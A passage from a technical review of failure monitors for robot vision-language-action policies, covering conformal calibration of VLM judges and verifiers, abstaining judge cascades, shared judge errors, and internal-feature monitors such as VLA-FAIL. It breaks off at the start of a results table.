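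The calibration depends on the query schedule. An engineer who calibrates with two queries per rollout and then deploys with four gives every healthy rollout more chances to reach a high score. In a triggered design like AESOP's, the calibration rollouts need the same trigger as deployment. Most of the effort in calibration goes into running and labelling the rollouts, and the computation is negligible. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) times three calibration methods for a robot failure detector at 0.1 to 1.3 milliseconds.

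### A verifier that chooses between plans

A judge can also act before the robot moves. In policy steering, the policy proposes several plans and another model, the verifier, picks the one that best fits the instruction. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, use conformal prediction to bound how often the verifier leaves out a right answer. Their system works as follows:

1. The policy samples ten plans from the current camera image. A world model, a network that predicts what the cameras will see after an action, imagines the outcome of each plan.
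2. Gemini 3 Flash describes each imagined outcome in a sentence, for example that the cup ends up in the left bin.
3. The program merges plans with the same description and adds the option "none of the above".
4. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the verifier, gives each option a probability.

A single action chunk is too short to show where a plan leads. The program therefore feeds the last imagined image back to the policy, which predicts the next chunk, and repeats this until the subtask is complete. The verifier runs at the start of each stage, such as grasping or placing, so it makes two or three judgments per task.

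For calibration, a person marks every correct option at every call, and the robot executes a correct one to reach the next stage. Yuan and colleagues then compute a non-conformity score for each task, which measures how poorly the verifier's probabilities fit the right answers:

κ = 1 − min over calls i, min over correct options y, of P(y | xᵢ).

Here xᵢ is the verifier's input at call i. Suppose the user asks the robot to put a cup in a bin without saying which bin. The verifier gives the correct grasp a probability of 0.9. At the placing stage, the left and right bins are both correct, and the verifier gives them probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35. The lowest of the three probabilities is 0.35, so κ is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65.

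Yuan and colleagues calibrated on 80 tasks with a target of 85%. Since 81 × 0.85 = 68.85, which rounds up to 69, the threshold q is the 69th-lowest of the 80 scores. In use, the verifier returns a prediction set of every option whose probability is at least 1 − q, which is 0.35 if q is 0.65.

The minimum over calls plays the same role as the maximum S in a monitor. If a new task's κ is no higher than q, which happens with a probability of at least 85%, every correct option at every call is probable enough to enter the set. The bound therefore covers the whole task. If each call had its own 85% bound, the chance of an error somewhere in three calls could reach 45%.

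Taking the minimum over options makes the guarantee stricter than in KnowNo, an earlier method for language-model planners, which guarantees that the set contains at least one correct option. Yuan and colleagues require the set to contain every correct option, so that the robot asks the user which bin they want instead of guessing.

### When the robot acts, asks or learns

The prediction set determines what happens next:

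- If it contains a single plan, the robot carries it out until the next call.
- If it contains several options, the robot asks the user a question. A VLM rewrites the instruction to include the answer, and the verifier judges again.
- If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to take over and correct its movements.

A small additional network learns from these corrections and adjusts the policy's actions. The policy then produces different plans, so Yuan and colleagues recalibrate the verifier.

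The guarantee holds even for an overconfident verifier, but the threshold would then admit so many options that the robot would ask all the time. Yuan and colleagues therefore split the judgement into parts. The model first lists what the user might have meant, with a probability for each intention θ, and then rates the options under each one. The final probability is

P(y) = Σ over θ of P(y | θ) P(θ).

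Suppose a user wants a block put in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten plans use the right-hand hole. The model heavily favours that hole when asked directly. If it first accounts for the possibility that the user may be left-handed, it assigns the probability of that intention to "none of the above", because no plan uses the left-hand hole.

In this method, the model writes out its probabilities as numbers. Yuan and colleagues also tried computing them from the answer tokens, but the token-based probabilities favoured certain options so strongly that other correct options were often left out of the set. Stated probabilities worked better in both simulation and the cup task, unlike in the LLaVA experiment two years earlier. An engineer should probably test both on the model they intend to use.

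### Results on the cup task

Yuan and colleagues tested the system on one simulated task, placing a nut on a peg, and two real-world tasks, placing a cup in a bin and inserting a block into a hole. Half of the instructions were ambiguous. Prediction sets based on the intention-based probabilities gave the best balance between covering the correct options and asking few questions. When the model reasoned step by step before rating the options, it treated almost every instruction as ambiguous, and the robot asked a question in nearly 100% of cases.

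The next table shows the results of the cup task, with 20 trials for each kind of instruction. The uncalibrated verifier is Forewarn, an earlier system that picks one option and never asks a question. "Help" means that a person takes over, not that they answer a question.

| Verifier | Instruction | Success | Failing plan executed | Help needed and requested | Help requested without need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
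| Uncalibrated | clear | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Uncalibrated | ambiguous | 50% | 40% | 0% | 10% |
| Calibrated | clear | 85% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Calibrated | ambiguous | 65% | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| Calibrated, after learning | clear | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Calibrated, after learning | ambiguous | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

The policy alone succeeded in 35% of trials. On ambiguous instructions, the uncalibrated verifier executed a failing plan in 8 of 20 trials and the calibrated one in 2. Part of this improvement comes from the user's answers, which the uncalibrated verifier never received. On clear instructions, the two differed by one trial. In the simulated task, the calibrated verifier did slightly worse, with 60% against 65%.

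The system also needed little human effort. Yuan and colleagues measured the share of each rollout's time steps in which a person corrected the robot, counting a question as one step. In the cup task, this share averaged 6%, compared with 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when the robot asked for help whenever several copies of its policy disagreed.

After learning, the robot succeeded in 34 of 40 cup trials (85%), which Yuan and colleagues present as support for their theorem. The match with the 85% target is partly a coincidence, because the theorem bounds how often the set leaves out a correct option, and success also requires the robot to carry out the plan properly. With only 40 trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from 70% to 94%. Results were lower in the simulated and block tasks, where the world model predicted contact poorly.

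### Coverage and false alarms

Coverage is the probability that a prediction set contains every correct option. A method can have high coverage and still raise many false alarms. For example, a set that always contains all the options has perfect coverage, but the robot then asks a question every time. The step-by-step version came close to this.

The coverage is also an average over all tasks. With equal numbers of clear and ambiguous instructions, a verifier that covered every clear one and only 70% of the ambiguous ones would meet the 85% target. If users gave a larger share of ambiguous instructions than the calibration set contained, coverage would fall below 85%. Coverage also depends on the size of the calibration set, and with 80 tasks, about one set in ten gives a true coverage below 80%.

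Yuan and colleagues also assume that the world model's predictions and Gemini's descriptions are correct. If the world model predicts that a block will slide into its hole when it would in fact jam, the robot can fail even if the verifier chooses correctly among the descriptions.

This averaging is a more serious problem for a failure monitor. Suppose the options are "ok" and "failure", and 90% of rollouts succeed. A judge that always answers "ok" is right 90% of the time, which meets an 85% coverage target, but it misses every failure. If the robot mostly fails, a judge that always answers "failure" could meet the same target while raising a false alarm on every success. Bounding missed failures and false alarms separately requires calibrating a threshold on one kind of rollout at a time.

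### A threshold set on the harmful cases

Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026), in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, apply this idea to deciding whether to rewrite a robot's instruction. A VLA may fail at an instruction but succeed when it is rephrased, so they trained a small VLM to rewrite the instruction while the robot works. But rewriting sometimes makes the robot worse, especially in unfamiliar scenes. Another small network therefore uses the first camera image and the instruction to predict how much rewriting would raise the success rate. The system rewrites the instruction only if this prediction passes a threshold.

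Jeong and colleagues set the threshold by applying the conformal rule only to harmful calibration cases, those in which rewriting lowered the measured success rate. The chance that the system rewrites in a new harmful case is then at most the target rate α. This bound holds whatever the share of harmful cases during deployment, because it applies within that class. With α = 10%, the rule needs at least nine harmful calibration cases. With fewer, the threshold becomes infinite and the system never rewrites.

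The table compares this threshold with the obvious choice of zero, which means rewriting whenever the network predicts no loss.

| Setting | Threshold | Rewrote in harmful cases | Rewrote in helpful cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | zero | 38.9% | 70.2% |
| Simulation | calibrated, α = 10% | 9.3% | 67.8% |
| Real arm | zero | 61.1% | 100% |
| Real arm | calibrated, α = 10% | 2.2% | 99.6% |

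In simulation, calibration removed about three quarters of the harmful rewrites and very few of the helpful ones, but it had only a small effect on task success. Over 10,000 simulated rollouts, the robot succeeded in 70.9% of them when the system always rewrote, 75.0% with a threshold of zero and 76.0% with the calibrated threshold.

The error rate in simulation also followed the target closely as Jeong and colleagues varied α from 5% to 40%. They split the same set of conditions at random into calibration and test rollouts, which makes the two exchangeable by design, so the result confirms that the rule works when its assumption holds. On the real arm, the percentages are consistent with 90 harmful episodes out of 360, probably all from one task, in which the robot puts a bowl on a microwave and closes the door. This is weak evidence about tasks where rewriting does harm for other reasons.

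### Bounding missed failures

A failure monitor can use the same rule with failed rollouts as the class. Let the engineer record m failures and compute the worst score S of each. The threshold is the score at rank

k = ⌊α(m + 1)⌋,

counted from the lowest, where these brackets mean rounding down. The monitor alarms when a score reaches the threshold. A new failure then stays below it, and goes unnoticed, with a probability of at most α. With 29 recorded failures and a 10% target, the threshold is the third-lowest score. No number of successful rollouts can replace these failures, because successes contain no information about how the judge scores a failure.

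An engineer who has both successful and failed rollouts can use them to set two limits on the alarm threshold. The successes give a minimum, below which false alarms will exceed their target, and the failures give a maximum, above which misses will exceed theirs. If the minimum is lower than the maximum, any threshold between them satisfies both bounds. If it is higher, the judge isn't accurate enough to meet both targets. The engineer then has to relax one target or let the judge withhold its verdict on scores between the two limits, which is how abstention-based methods obtain their guarantees.

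### When new failures differ from the recorded ones

The bound on misses assumes that new failures resemble the recorded ones. Suppose an engineer records 29 dropped objects and calibrates for at most 10% misses. Later, 30% of the robot's failures are parts that stop just short of their proper position, and the judge misses all of them. Its miss rate can then reach 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 37%, even though the calculation was correct. False alarms would not rise, so the engineer would get no warning. New conditions can also push false alarms above their bound, but those errors are easier to notice because the robot stops when nothing is wrong.

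Jeong and colleagues state the same limit for their guarantee, which holds only when changes to the scene or instruction follow the calibration distribution. They calibrated on altered scenes and instructions that the networks had not seen in training. *SAFECAST* studies a similar approach for failure detectors, using small targeted changes to the scene. This approach widens the range of conditions the bound covers, but only to changes that someone anticipated.

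An engineer could also calibrate a separate threshold for each known kind of failure and use the lowest one. The bound would then hold for every recorded kind, however often each occurs in use. A 5% target would require at least 19 recorded failures of each kind, or 95 for five kinds. The lower threshold would also cause more false alarms.

### Changing the prompt or the model

A calibrated threshold is valid only for the exact judge it was calibrated on. A new prompt, a different number of video frames or a new model version changes the scores, so the threshold's guarantee no longer holds. This is a practical problem with commercial models, which a vendor may update or withdraw. Even a small change can matter. For example, including one example video in Sentinel's prompt made Claude raise more false alarms.

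Recalibrating the judge doesn't always require running the robot. If the judge's verdicts don't affect the robot's actions, the engineer can run the new version of the judge on the existing labelled videos, which takes 100 queries for 50 rollouts with two queries each. The engineer should choose the new prompt using other rollouts, because tuning it on the calibration videos would make their scores unrepresentative of scores on new videos. Changing the robot's policy takes more work because it alters the rollouts, so the engineer has to record a new set.

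## Trust or Escalate: language-model judges that abstain

Letting a judge abstain makes it possible to guarantee more about the verdicts it does give. The most developed guarantee of this kind comes from text evaluation, where *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses language models in place of human graders. The model reads two summaries of a document, or two chatbot answers to a question, and predicts which one people would prefer. If its confidence is too low, it abstains, and a stronger model can take over.

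### What the method promises

The engineer chooses a target error rate α and a second rate δ, which is the accepted risk of drawing an unlucky calibration set. The method then looks for a threshold λ on the judge's confidence c(x). With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, this threshold satisfies

P(the verdict matches the human majority | c(x) ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α.

With α and δ both at 10%, at least nine in ten calibration sets give a threshold at which at least 90% of accepted verdicts match the human ones. This guarantee is stronger than that of the plain conformal rule, which bounds the error rate only on average over calibration sets.

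The promise covers accepted verdicts only. A judge that abstains on everything except the easiest cases can keep it and still be useless, so the acceptance rate, the share of cases that get a verdict, matters just as much. (The papers call this rate coverage, a word that means something else for prediction sets.)

### Confidence from simulated annotators

The guarantee holds for any confidence score, but a poor one makes the judge abstain often. Jung and colleagues found that GPT-4 was overconfident whether they used the probability of its answer or asked it to state its confidence. On one set of chatbot answers, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 22 percentage points with both methods.

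Their alternative imitates a panel of people. The prompt shows the model a few past choices by one human annotator and asks it to predict that annotator's next choice. The program repeats this with examples from other annotators, usually five in all, and averages the probabilities:

c(x) = max over answers y of (1/N) Σⱼ pⱼ(y | x).

Here N is the number of simulated annotators and pⱼ is the model's probability after it reads the examples from annotator j. If five prompts give answer A probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, the confidence is their average, 0.75, although the first prompt alone would have given 0.95. Averaging over simulated annotators reduced GPT-4's gap from 22 points to 9.5.

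The method might also help a model that judges robot failures, even though whether a gripper is holding a cup is a matter of fact rather than taste. In a control experiment, Jung and colleagues replaced the annotators' choices in the examples with random ones, and the gap still fell to 11 points. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from varying the prompt and averaging, which would also work with robot videos.

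### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

Suppose the judge accepts n calibration cases at some threshold and gets k of them wrong. The observed error rate k/n could be low by luck, so the method uses an upper bound instead, which is the largest error rate r for which

P(Bin(n, r) ≤ k) ≥ δ.

Bin(n, r) is the number of errors in n independent verdicts, each wrong with probability r. If k is zero, the calculation is the same as for a bare verdict with no observed false alarms.

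An engineer who tries a hundred thresholds and keeps the best will probably find one that passes by luck. To guard against this, Jung and colleagues build on *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2022), which treats the choice of threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. They run the tests in a fixed order, from the strictest threshold to the most lenient, and stop at the first one that fails.

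The next table shows such a search on an invented calibration set of 100 verdicts, with α and δ at 10%.

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 25 | 0 | 0% | 8.8% | pass |
| 0.90 | 40 | 1 | 2.5% | 9.4% | pass |
| 0.85 | 55 | 2 | 3.6% | 9.4% | pass |
| 0.80 | 65 | 4 | 6.2% | 11.9% | fail, stop |
| 0.75 | 80 | 4 | 5.0% | 9.7% | not tested |

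The search ends with a threshold of 0.85, so the judge gives a verdict in 55 cases and abstains in 45. The observed error rate at 0.80 is well below 10%, but 65 verdicts are too few to rule out a true rate of 11.9%. The last threshold would have passed if tested alone, but the search never reaches it.

The guarantee holds because the search stops at the first threshold that fails its test. A threshold is bad if its true error rate is above 10%. The search can end on a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, which has at most a 10% chance of happening. This limit holds no matter how many thresholds come later.

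If the search starts at a very strict threshold, it can stop immediately with nothing accepted, because with fewer than 22 accepted verdicts the bound stays above 10% even if every verdict is right. The engineer has to choose a starting threshold that avoids this, and has to do so before seeing which verdicts were right.

### Escalating to a stronger judge

In a cascade, a cheap judge handles each case first. If its confidence is below the threshold, it passes the case to a stronger judge. If the last judge also abstains, the case gets no verdict. Jung and colleagues used Mistral-7B, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4. They calibrated each judge only on the cases that earlier judges had declined, because those are the cases it will receive.

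Calibration could set any judge's threshold too low by chance, so the method divides δ among the judges. If δ is 10% and there are two judges, each gets 5%. Each judge then needs more accepted verdicts to pass, and a small calibration set may not contain enough. In the invented example, all five thresholds would now fail, because even a perfect record needs 29 accepted verdicts instead of 22.

Jung and colleagues used 500 calibration cases and repeated each experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data. The table shows the results for summaries, with a target of 90% agreement and δ at 10%.

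| Method | Acceptance rate | Trials that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no abstention | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, threshold fixed at 0.9 | 90% | 42% |
| GPT-4, lowest threshold with an observed error rate under 10% | 58% | 48% |
| Cascade with the upper bound | 56% | 91% |

The method in the third row omits the upper bound. Its acceptance rate is only two points higher than the cascade's, but it misses the target about half the time.

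The cheaper models produced more than half of the cascade's verdicts, but this did not always save money, because each simulated annotator requires a separate query. On chatbot answers, the cascade with five simulated annotators cost 2.8 times as much as querying GPT-4 once per case. With one simulated annotator, it cost 0.66 times as much as the GPT-4 baseline, and the acceptance rate fell only from 63% to 61%.

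The judges also tended to abstain where people disagreed. Human annotators agreed with the majority 90% of the time on cases the judges decided and 82% of the time on cases they abstained from. A robot's judge should likewise abstain on cases such as the clips in Chen's test that a person could not judge.

### More than two answer options

Jung and colleagues tested their method only on choices between two answers. When Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, had judges pick the best of 5, 10 or 20 answers, its guarantee did not hold. With a target of 81% agreement and δ at 10%, the method should have met the target in at least 90% of trials. With Qwen2.5-72B judging summaries, it met the target in 82% of trials with 5 options and only 50% with 20.

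Li and colleagues blame the confidence score. The probabilities must add up to one, so more options leave less for each, and a higher score no longer reliably means a more accurate verdict. Their remedy has two steps:

1. Rank the options by their average probability over the simulated annotators. The conformal rule sets the length of a shortlist that contains the human choice with a probability of at least 90%.
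2. Measure confidence by the gap between the two best options on the shortlist. The fixed-order search finds a threshold at which at most 10% of accepted verdicts are wrong, counting only cases where the shortlist contains the human choice.

Multiplying the two rates gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. This requires the extra assumption that the shortlist misses the human choice no more often in accepted cases than overall. In the configurations that Li and colleagues checked, the shortlist missed less often as confidence rose.

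They also built five cascades that chose the best of ten summaries. With the original method, the cascades met the target in 64% to 68% of trials and accepted 57% to 63% of cases. With the shortlist, they met it in 91% to 94% of trials and accepted 74% to 81% of cases.

The improvement is large, but the explanation is probably incomplete. The argument for stopping at the first failure does not depend on higher confidence meaning fewer errors. A score that orders errors poorly should therefore lower the acceptance rate without breaking the guarantee. Part of the shortfall may come from how Li and colleagues measured success. They tested each threshold on a sample as small as the calibration set, so a valid threshold can fall below the target by chance. By a rough calculation, a threshold right at the limit would then appear to succeed in about 82% of trials instead of 90%. That would explain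 the result with 5 options but not the one with 20.

Some of the published figures are also hard to reconcile. With GPT-OSS-120B judging summaries, agreement averaged 89% with a standard deviation of 1 point, yet 3.2% of trials reportedly missed the 81% target. With that average and standard deviation, fewer than 2% of trials could fall below 81%, whatever the shape of the distribution. Li and colleagues may have counted trials with no valid threshold as failures and left them out of the average.

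A monitor that answers only "ok" or "failure" avoids this problem because it has just two options. The problem could affect a model that also chooses what to do next, like the one that picks a path for Christensen and colleagues' boat.

### Errors that judges share

Escalation improves accuracy only where the second judge is right and the first is wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested how often that happens with Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. Jev might be expected to make different mistakes from a language model that reasons before answering, because the two work so differently.

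One study compared Jev with three inexpensive language models on about 5,000 judgements that people had also made. It took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets with graded ratings, 84 in all. The three models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%. If their errors were independent of Jev's, they would have done so about 50% of the time. More expensive models from the same vendors gave Jev's wrong answer 95% of the time.

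This overlap severely limits how much accuracy a cascade can gain. A cascade that started with Jev and used an inexpensive model as the second stage was never more than 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge, even when Rao and Callison-Burch chose the threshold on the test data. But on seven of the nine datasets in the main experiment, a cascade matched the best language model for less than half its cost.

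*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) pairs Jev with a much stronger judge, GPT-6 Astra. The table sorts 4,850 judgements into overlapping groups by Jev's confidence.

| Jev's confidence | Judgements | Jev correct | GPT-6 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,332 | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| 0.9 or more | 3,744 | 94.7% | 94.4% |
| below 0.9 | 1,106 | 67.7% | 75.0% |
| below 0.6 | 214 | 55.1% | 69.6% |

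When Jev's confidence was 1, Jev and GPT-6 were both right or both wrong on all but 2 of the 2,332 judgements. Jev got about 51 of these wrong, but escalating them all to GPT-6 would have corrected at most two of those errors. When Jev's confidence was below 0.6, GPT-6 was right in 63 of the 96 cases that Jev got wrong. It was also wrong in about 32 cases that Jev got right, so escalation corrected about 31 more errors than it caused.

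A cascade with a threshold fixed in advance passed 31% of 1,610 new cases to GPT-6. The cascade was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. Escalation can therefore preserve a strong judge's accuracy at a lower cost, but it does not correct errors that both judges make confidently.

Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the human labels. In Rao and Callison-Burch's data, the human raters disagreed with one another on 62 of the 72 confident errors that had several ratings. In a sample of factual answers from the GPT-6 comparison, a person re-examined 26 that both judges had supposedly got wrong and found that the evidence did not support the label for 24.

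Judges can also be very confident when they are often wrong. On 200 general chatbot answers with no reference text to check against, Jev was right 54% of the time with an average confidence of 91%. Another strong model, GPT-5.4, was right 56% of the time and was even more confident. FailBench's assembly attempts, where the judges were close to chance, may be a similar case for robots. The threshold search will detect the problem and reject the threshold if the calibration set contains enough such cases, but the method can't detect them if they appear only after deployment.

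Shared errors make the second judge less accurate on the cases it receives, so it has to abstain more often. Jung and colleagues' guarantee still holds, because calibration counts shared errors like any other errors.

Models that judge robot failures may share fewer mistakes. Those in FailBench mostly made different mistakes, but that comparison included errors at every level of confidence, and combining the models' votes still helped little.

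### The guarantee on a robot that rarely fails

When failures are rare, an agreement guarantee has the same weakness as a coverage target. Suppose a robot fails in 5% of its rollouts and the judge always answers "ok" with full confidence. With 200 calibration rollouts, 10 of them failures, the upper bound on its error rate is 7.6%, so the judge passes a test for 90% agreement. It then accepts every rollout and misses every failure. A judge that detects 90% of failures with a 10% false-alarm rate would be far more useful, but it would probably fail the same test because its agreement is only 90%.

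Certifying the "ok" and "failure" verdicts separately would not help, because 95% of the first judge's "ok" verdicts are correct and it gives no "failure" verdicts to check.

As with coverage, the engineer can fix this by setting a separate bound for each true outcome. For failed rollouts, the engineer can require that at most 10% receive an accepted "ok". Certifying this with 90% confidence takes at least 22 recorded failures, none of them accepted as "ok". The judge that always answers "ok" would fail this test immediately. At a 5% failure rate, the robot needs about 440 rollouts to produce 22 failures, unless the engineer provokes them. A second test on successful rollouts can limit false alarms in the same way.

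As with the conformal rule, each calibration rollout should count only once, for example by its first accepted verdict.

### What the robot does when the judge abstains

A judge that grades summaries can leave a hard case for a person to review later, but a moving robot has to do something while it waits, and its default action determines whether an abstention counts as an alarm. In a hypothetical example, the judge abstains on 10% of successful rollouts and 40% of failed ones, wrongly labels 2% of successes "failure", and wrongly labels 4% of failures "ok".

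| Default after an abstention | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 96% | 12% |
| Continue | 56% | 2% |

If 5% of rollouts fail, 97.6% of the accepted verdicts are correct in both rows, so two monitors that behave very differently get the same agreement guarantee. When certifying errors, the engineer has to count abstentions as misses if the robot continues and as false alarms if it stops.

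Escalating to a stronger judge postpones this decision, but the robot then needs a safe way to wait, as in AESOP. In a live test on text, a cascade of Jev followed by GPT-6 took a median of 0.27 seconds, compared with 2.1 seconds for GPT-6 alone. But the cases that reached GPT-6 had to wait for both judges. On a robot, these would be the cases where the situation is least clear.

Sentinel, AESOP, Guardian and CARE do not select their verdicts this way. Zheng and colleagues came closer by passing LLaVA's uncertain verdicts to a person, but their cut-off has no guarantee. Yuan and colleagues provide a guarantee, but it limits how often the verifier leaves out a correct option, not how often an accepted verdict is wrong.

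## VLA-FAIL and internal-feature probes: monitors without an outside language model

Calibration and abstention make a language model's verdict safer to use, but the robot still has to wait for it. A second statistical score would remove the wait if it caught the calm failures that action consistency misses. *VLA-FAIL* pairs two such scores, both computed from the policy itself. Two other projects try to infer the type of failure from a policy's internal signals, which would replace the language model in another of its tasks.

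### The two scores in VLA-FAIL

The first score, action chunk consistency (ACC), compares the overlapping parts of consecutive chunks, as STAC does, but uses only the one chunk the policy already produces. It averages the differences between the old and new planned gripper positions and divides them by the distance the gripper is about to move. Along one axis, a 2 cm mismatch counts as 0.5 during a slow 4 cm motion but 0.1 during a fast 20 cm one.

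A single change of plan is often harmless, so ACC smooths the result. If c_t is the latest comparison, the score is

A_t = 0.9 A_(t−1) + 0.1 c_t.

One contradiction therefore adds only a tenth of its size to the score. If a policy starts contradicting itself at every decision, the score takes seven decisions to rise just over halfway to its new level. Unlike STAC's running sum, the score falls again when the policy stops contradicting itself.

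The second score, the last-layer Mahalanobis distance (LLMD), measures how unfamiliar the policy's internal state is. Just before its output layer, the policy has a vector of 1,024 numbers, called features, for each action in the chunk. After training, a program runs the policy over its training data and records the mean μ_s and covariance Σ_s of the features at each position s in the chunk. During a rollout, the score is

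max over s of (f_s − μ_s)ᵀ Σ_s⁻¹ (f_s − μ_s),

where f_s is the current feature vector. The covariance scales each deviation by how much the features normally vary. For a single feature with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 is three standard deviations away and scores 9.

The policies in this study turn random noise into actions, so their features change with the noise even when the camera image stays the same. VLA-FAIL removes this variation by always computing the features from the same stored noise sample.

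ACC works best when the robot makes rapid, jerky motions. LLMD tends to do better when the policy repeatedly retries a failed action or falls back on a default motion that does not suit the scene. LLMD also tends to raise its alarm earlier because it needs no smoothing.

### Thresholds and computing cost

The monitor raises an alarm when either score exceeds its own conformal threshold. Each threshold is set on 20 successful rollouts with a 5% target for false alarms. With so few rollouts, the threshold is the highest of the 20 scores. This gives each score an average false-alarm rate of at most 4.8%, and alarming on either score could double that.

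Monitoring adds very little delay. On a single GPU, it lengthened each decision from 136 to 139 milliseconds for X-VLA, a policy with 0.9 billion parameters, and from 77 to 78 milliseconds for π₀.₅, which has 3.6 billion. Processing the training data took a little over an hour. An engineer without access to a policy's training data could still compute ACC, but not LLMD.

### Results on six real tasks

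The robot arm stacked two small blocks, put red cubes in a drawer, nested cups, moved a toy carrot into a pot, stacked two T-shaped pieces, and put a cup of the requested colour in a toy mixer. Each policy attempted most tasks about 80 times, roughly 50 in familiar layouts and 30 in altered ones. Every rollout ran to the time limit even after the robot had succeeded, so a monitor could not recognise failures by their length.

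| Policy and task | ACC: detection rate | LLMD: detection rate | Either: detection rate | Either: false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA, blocks | 47% | 7% | 52% | 0% |
| X-VLA, drawer | 40% | 96% | 96% | 7% |
| X-VLA, cups | 94% | 44% | 96% | 8% |
| X-VLA, kitchen | 100% | 100% | 100% | 14% |
| X-VLA, T-shaped pieces | 89% | 87% | 89% | 0% |
| X-VLA, mixer | 90% | 89% | 92% | 17% |
| π₀.₅, blocks | 82% | 3% | 82% | 14% |
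| π₀.₅, drawer | 50% | 61% | 69% | 33% |
| π₀.₅, kitchen | 89% | 1% | 89% | 12% |
| π₀.₅, T-shaped pieces | 35% | 53% | 66% | 0% |
| π₀.₅, mixer | 17% | 24% | 33% | 0% |

The table leaves out π₀.₅ on the cup task because the published figures are identical to those for X-VLA, presumably by mistake.

The two scores complement each other on some tasks. With X-VLA, LLMD found most of the drawer failures and ACC found most of the cup failures. But with π₀.₅, LLMD caught almost no failures on the block and kitchen tasks. *VLA-FAIL* attributes such results to outliers in the small calibration sets. When the threshold is the highest of 20 scores, one success with an unusually high score can raise it so much that the monitor misses almost every failure.

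The false-alarm rates are uncertain because calibration used 20 successes per task, which left few for testing on some tasks. By a rough count, X-VLA had only about six successful test rollouts on the mixer and two on the T-shaped pieces. The 33% false-alarm rate for π₀.₅ on the drawer is harder to dismiss because it comes from about 67 successes. ACC alone raised false alarms in 25% of them. If the 20 calibration rollouts were drawn at random, a rate that high would occur by chance less than 1% of the time on any one task. With so many tasks and scores, it could still be chance, so the rate is worth checking on new rollouts.

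### The baselines and the simulated test

*VLA-FAIL* compares its scores with STAC, the entropy of the policy's actions, and a score based on the policy's training loss. None of these baselines is a VLM monitor, and the paper calls VLM-based methods complementary but unsuitable for fast detection. The three baselines were also too slow to run live because each needed 32 samples per decision, so the team computed them from recordings.

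The extra samples sometimes improved detection. For π₀.₅ on the mixer, the entropy score caught 77% of failures with 1% false alarms, while ACC and LLMD together caught 33%. Most of these failures were therefore detectable from the policy's actions, even though VLA-FAIL's scores missed most of them. STAC was inconsistent across tasks. With X-VLA, it caught every failure on the cups and none on the other five tasks.

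The larger test used LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark that varies the conditions of standard tasks. It has four task groups, with more than 2,300 rollouts per group and 100 calibration successes. For π₀.₅, the two scores together caught 78% to 94% of failures, with false-alarm rates of about 7% to 14%. Adding LLMD to ACC helped most in the group that varies the objects, where detection rose from 58% to 78% and false alarms from 4% to 11%. In the group that varies the objects' positions, detection rose by less than one percentage point and false alarms by about three. The corresponding figures for X-VLA contain an error, since the combined monitor's detection rate is lower than that of LLMD alone, which is impossible under the OR rule.

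Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many unnecessary stops when failures are rare. In the group with varied objects, π₀.₅ succeeded in 88% of rollouts, and fewer than half of the alarms were for real failures.

*VLA-FAIL* also introduces a measure that combines detection time with the share of alarms that are correct. A missed failure counts as detected at the time limit, and lower values are better. On LIBERO-Plus with X-VLA, the combined monitor scored 0.18, compared with 0.20 for LLMD, 0.27 for ACC and 0.31 for STAC. With π₀.₅, it scored 0.47, slightly worse than the entropy score's 0.43.

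### Failures in which the plans agree

VLA-FAIL can miss failures that look normal in both features and actions, for example when a policy confidently stops or ignores the instruction. If a robot freezes over a cup, each new plan keeps it in place, so successive plans agree almost perfectly.

*FailureSpot* addresses freezing by also measuring the size of the planned actions. Very small actions suggest a frozen robot, and very large ones suggest random motion. It adds the sizes to a consistency score, with adjustable weights, and uses the total as a provisional failure label for each time step. A small network first learns to predict these labels from the policy's internal features. People then mark the failed time steps in the rollouts where the network is least certain, and the network trains on these human labels too.

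A weighted sum cannot treat both very small and very large actions as signs of failure. If the weights are positive, a frozen robot gets a low score, so its provisional label indicates normal operation. The human labels can correct this because they mark idle and stuck robots as failures, but these labels require recorded failures.

Stillness alone is also an ambiguous sign of failure. In VLA-FAIL's experiments, the robot returned to its home position after finishing a task and stood still until the time limit, so an alarm for stillness would have gone off in every successful run. Judging whether a robot has stopped too early requires knowing whether the task is done, and a VLM can answer that kind of question from the image and the instruction.

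### Predicting the type of failure

An alarm is more useful if it also identifies the problem, since a robot could retry a failed grasp but may need help if it has picked up the wrong object. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* tests whether a small network, called a probe, can identify the problem from a policy's internal features. The probe outputs a failure score and a probability for each of ten failure types, and it adds about 0.1 milliseconds per decision.

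The probe needs recorded failures to train on. An outside model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, labelled the type and starting time of each failure in the training videos beforehand, at about one cent per failed rollout. The probe learned only from the part of each failed rollout before the failure began, so that it would recognise signs of a coming failure instead of its aftermath.

The next table shows how often the probe's most likely type was correct at its first alarm. The researchers merged rare types and gave each remaining type equal weight, so chance is 14% in simulation and 20% on the real robot.

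| Test | Chance | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
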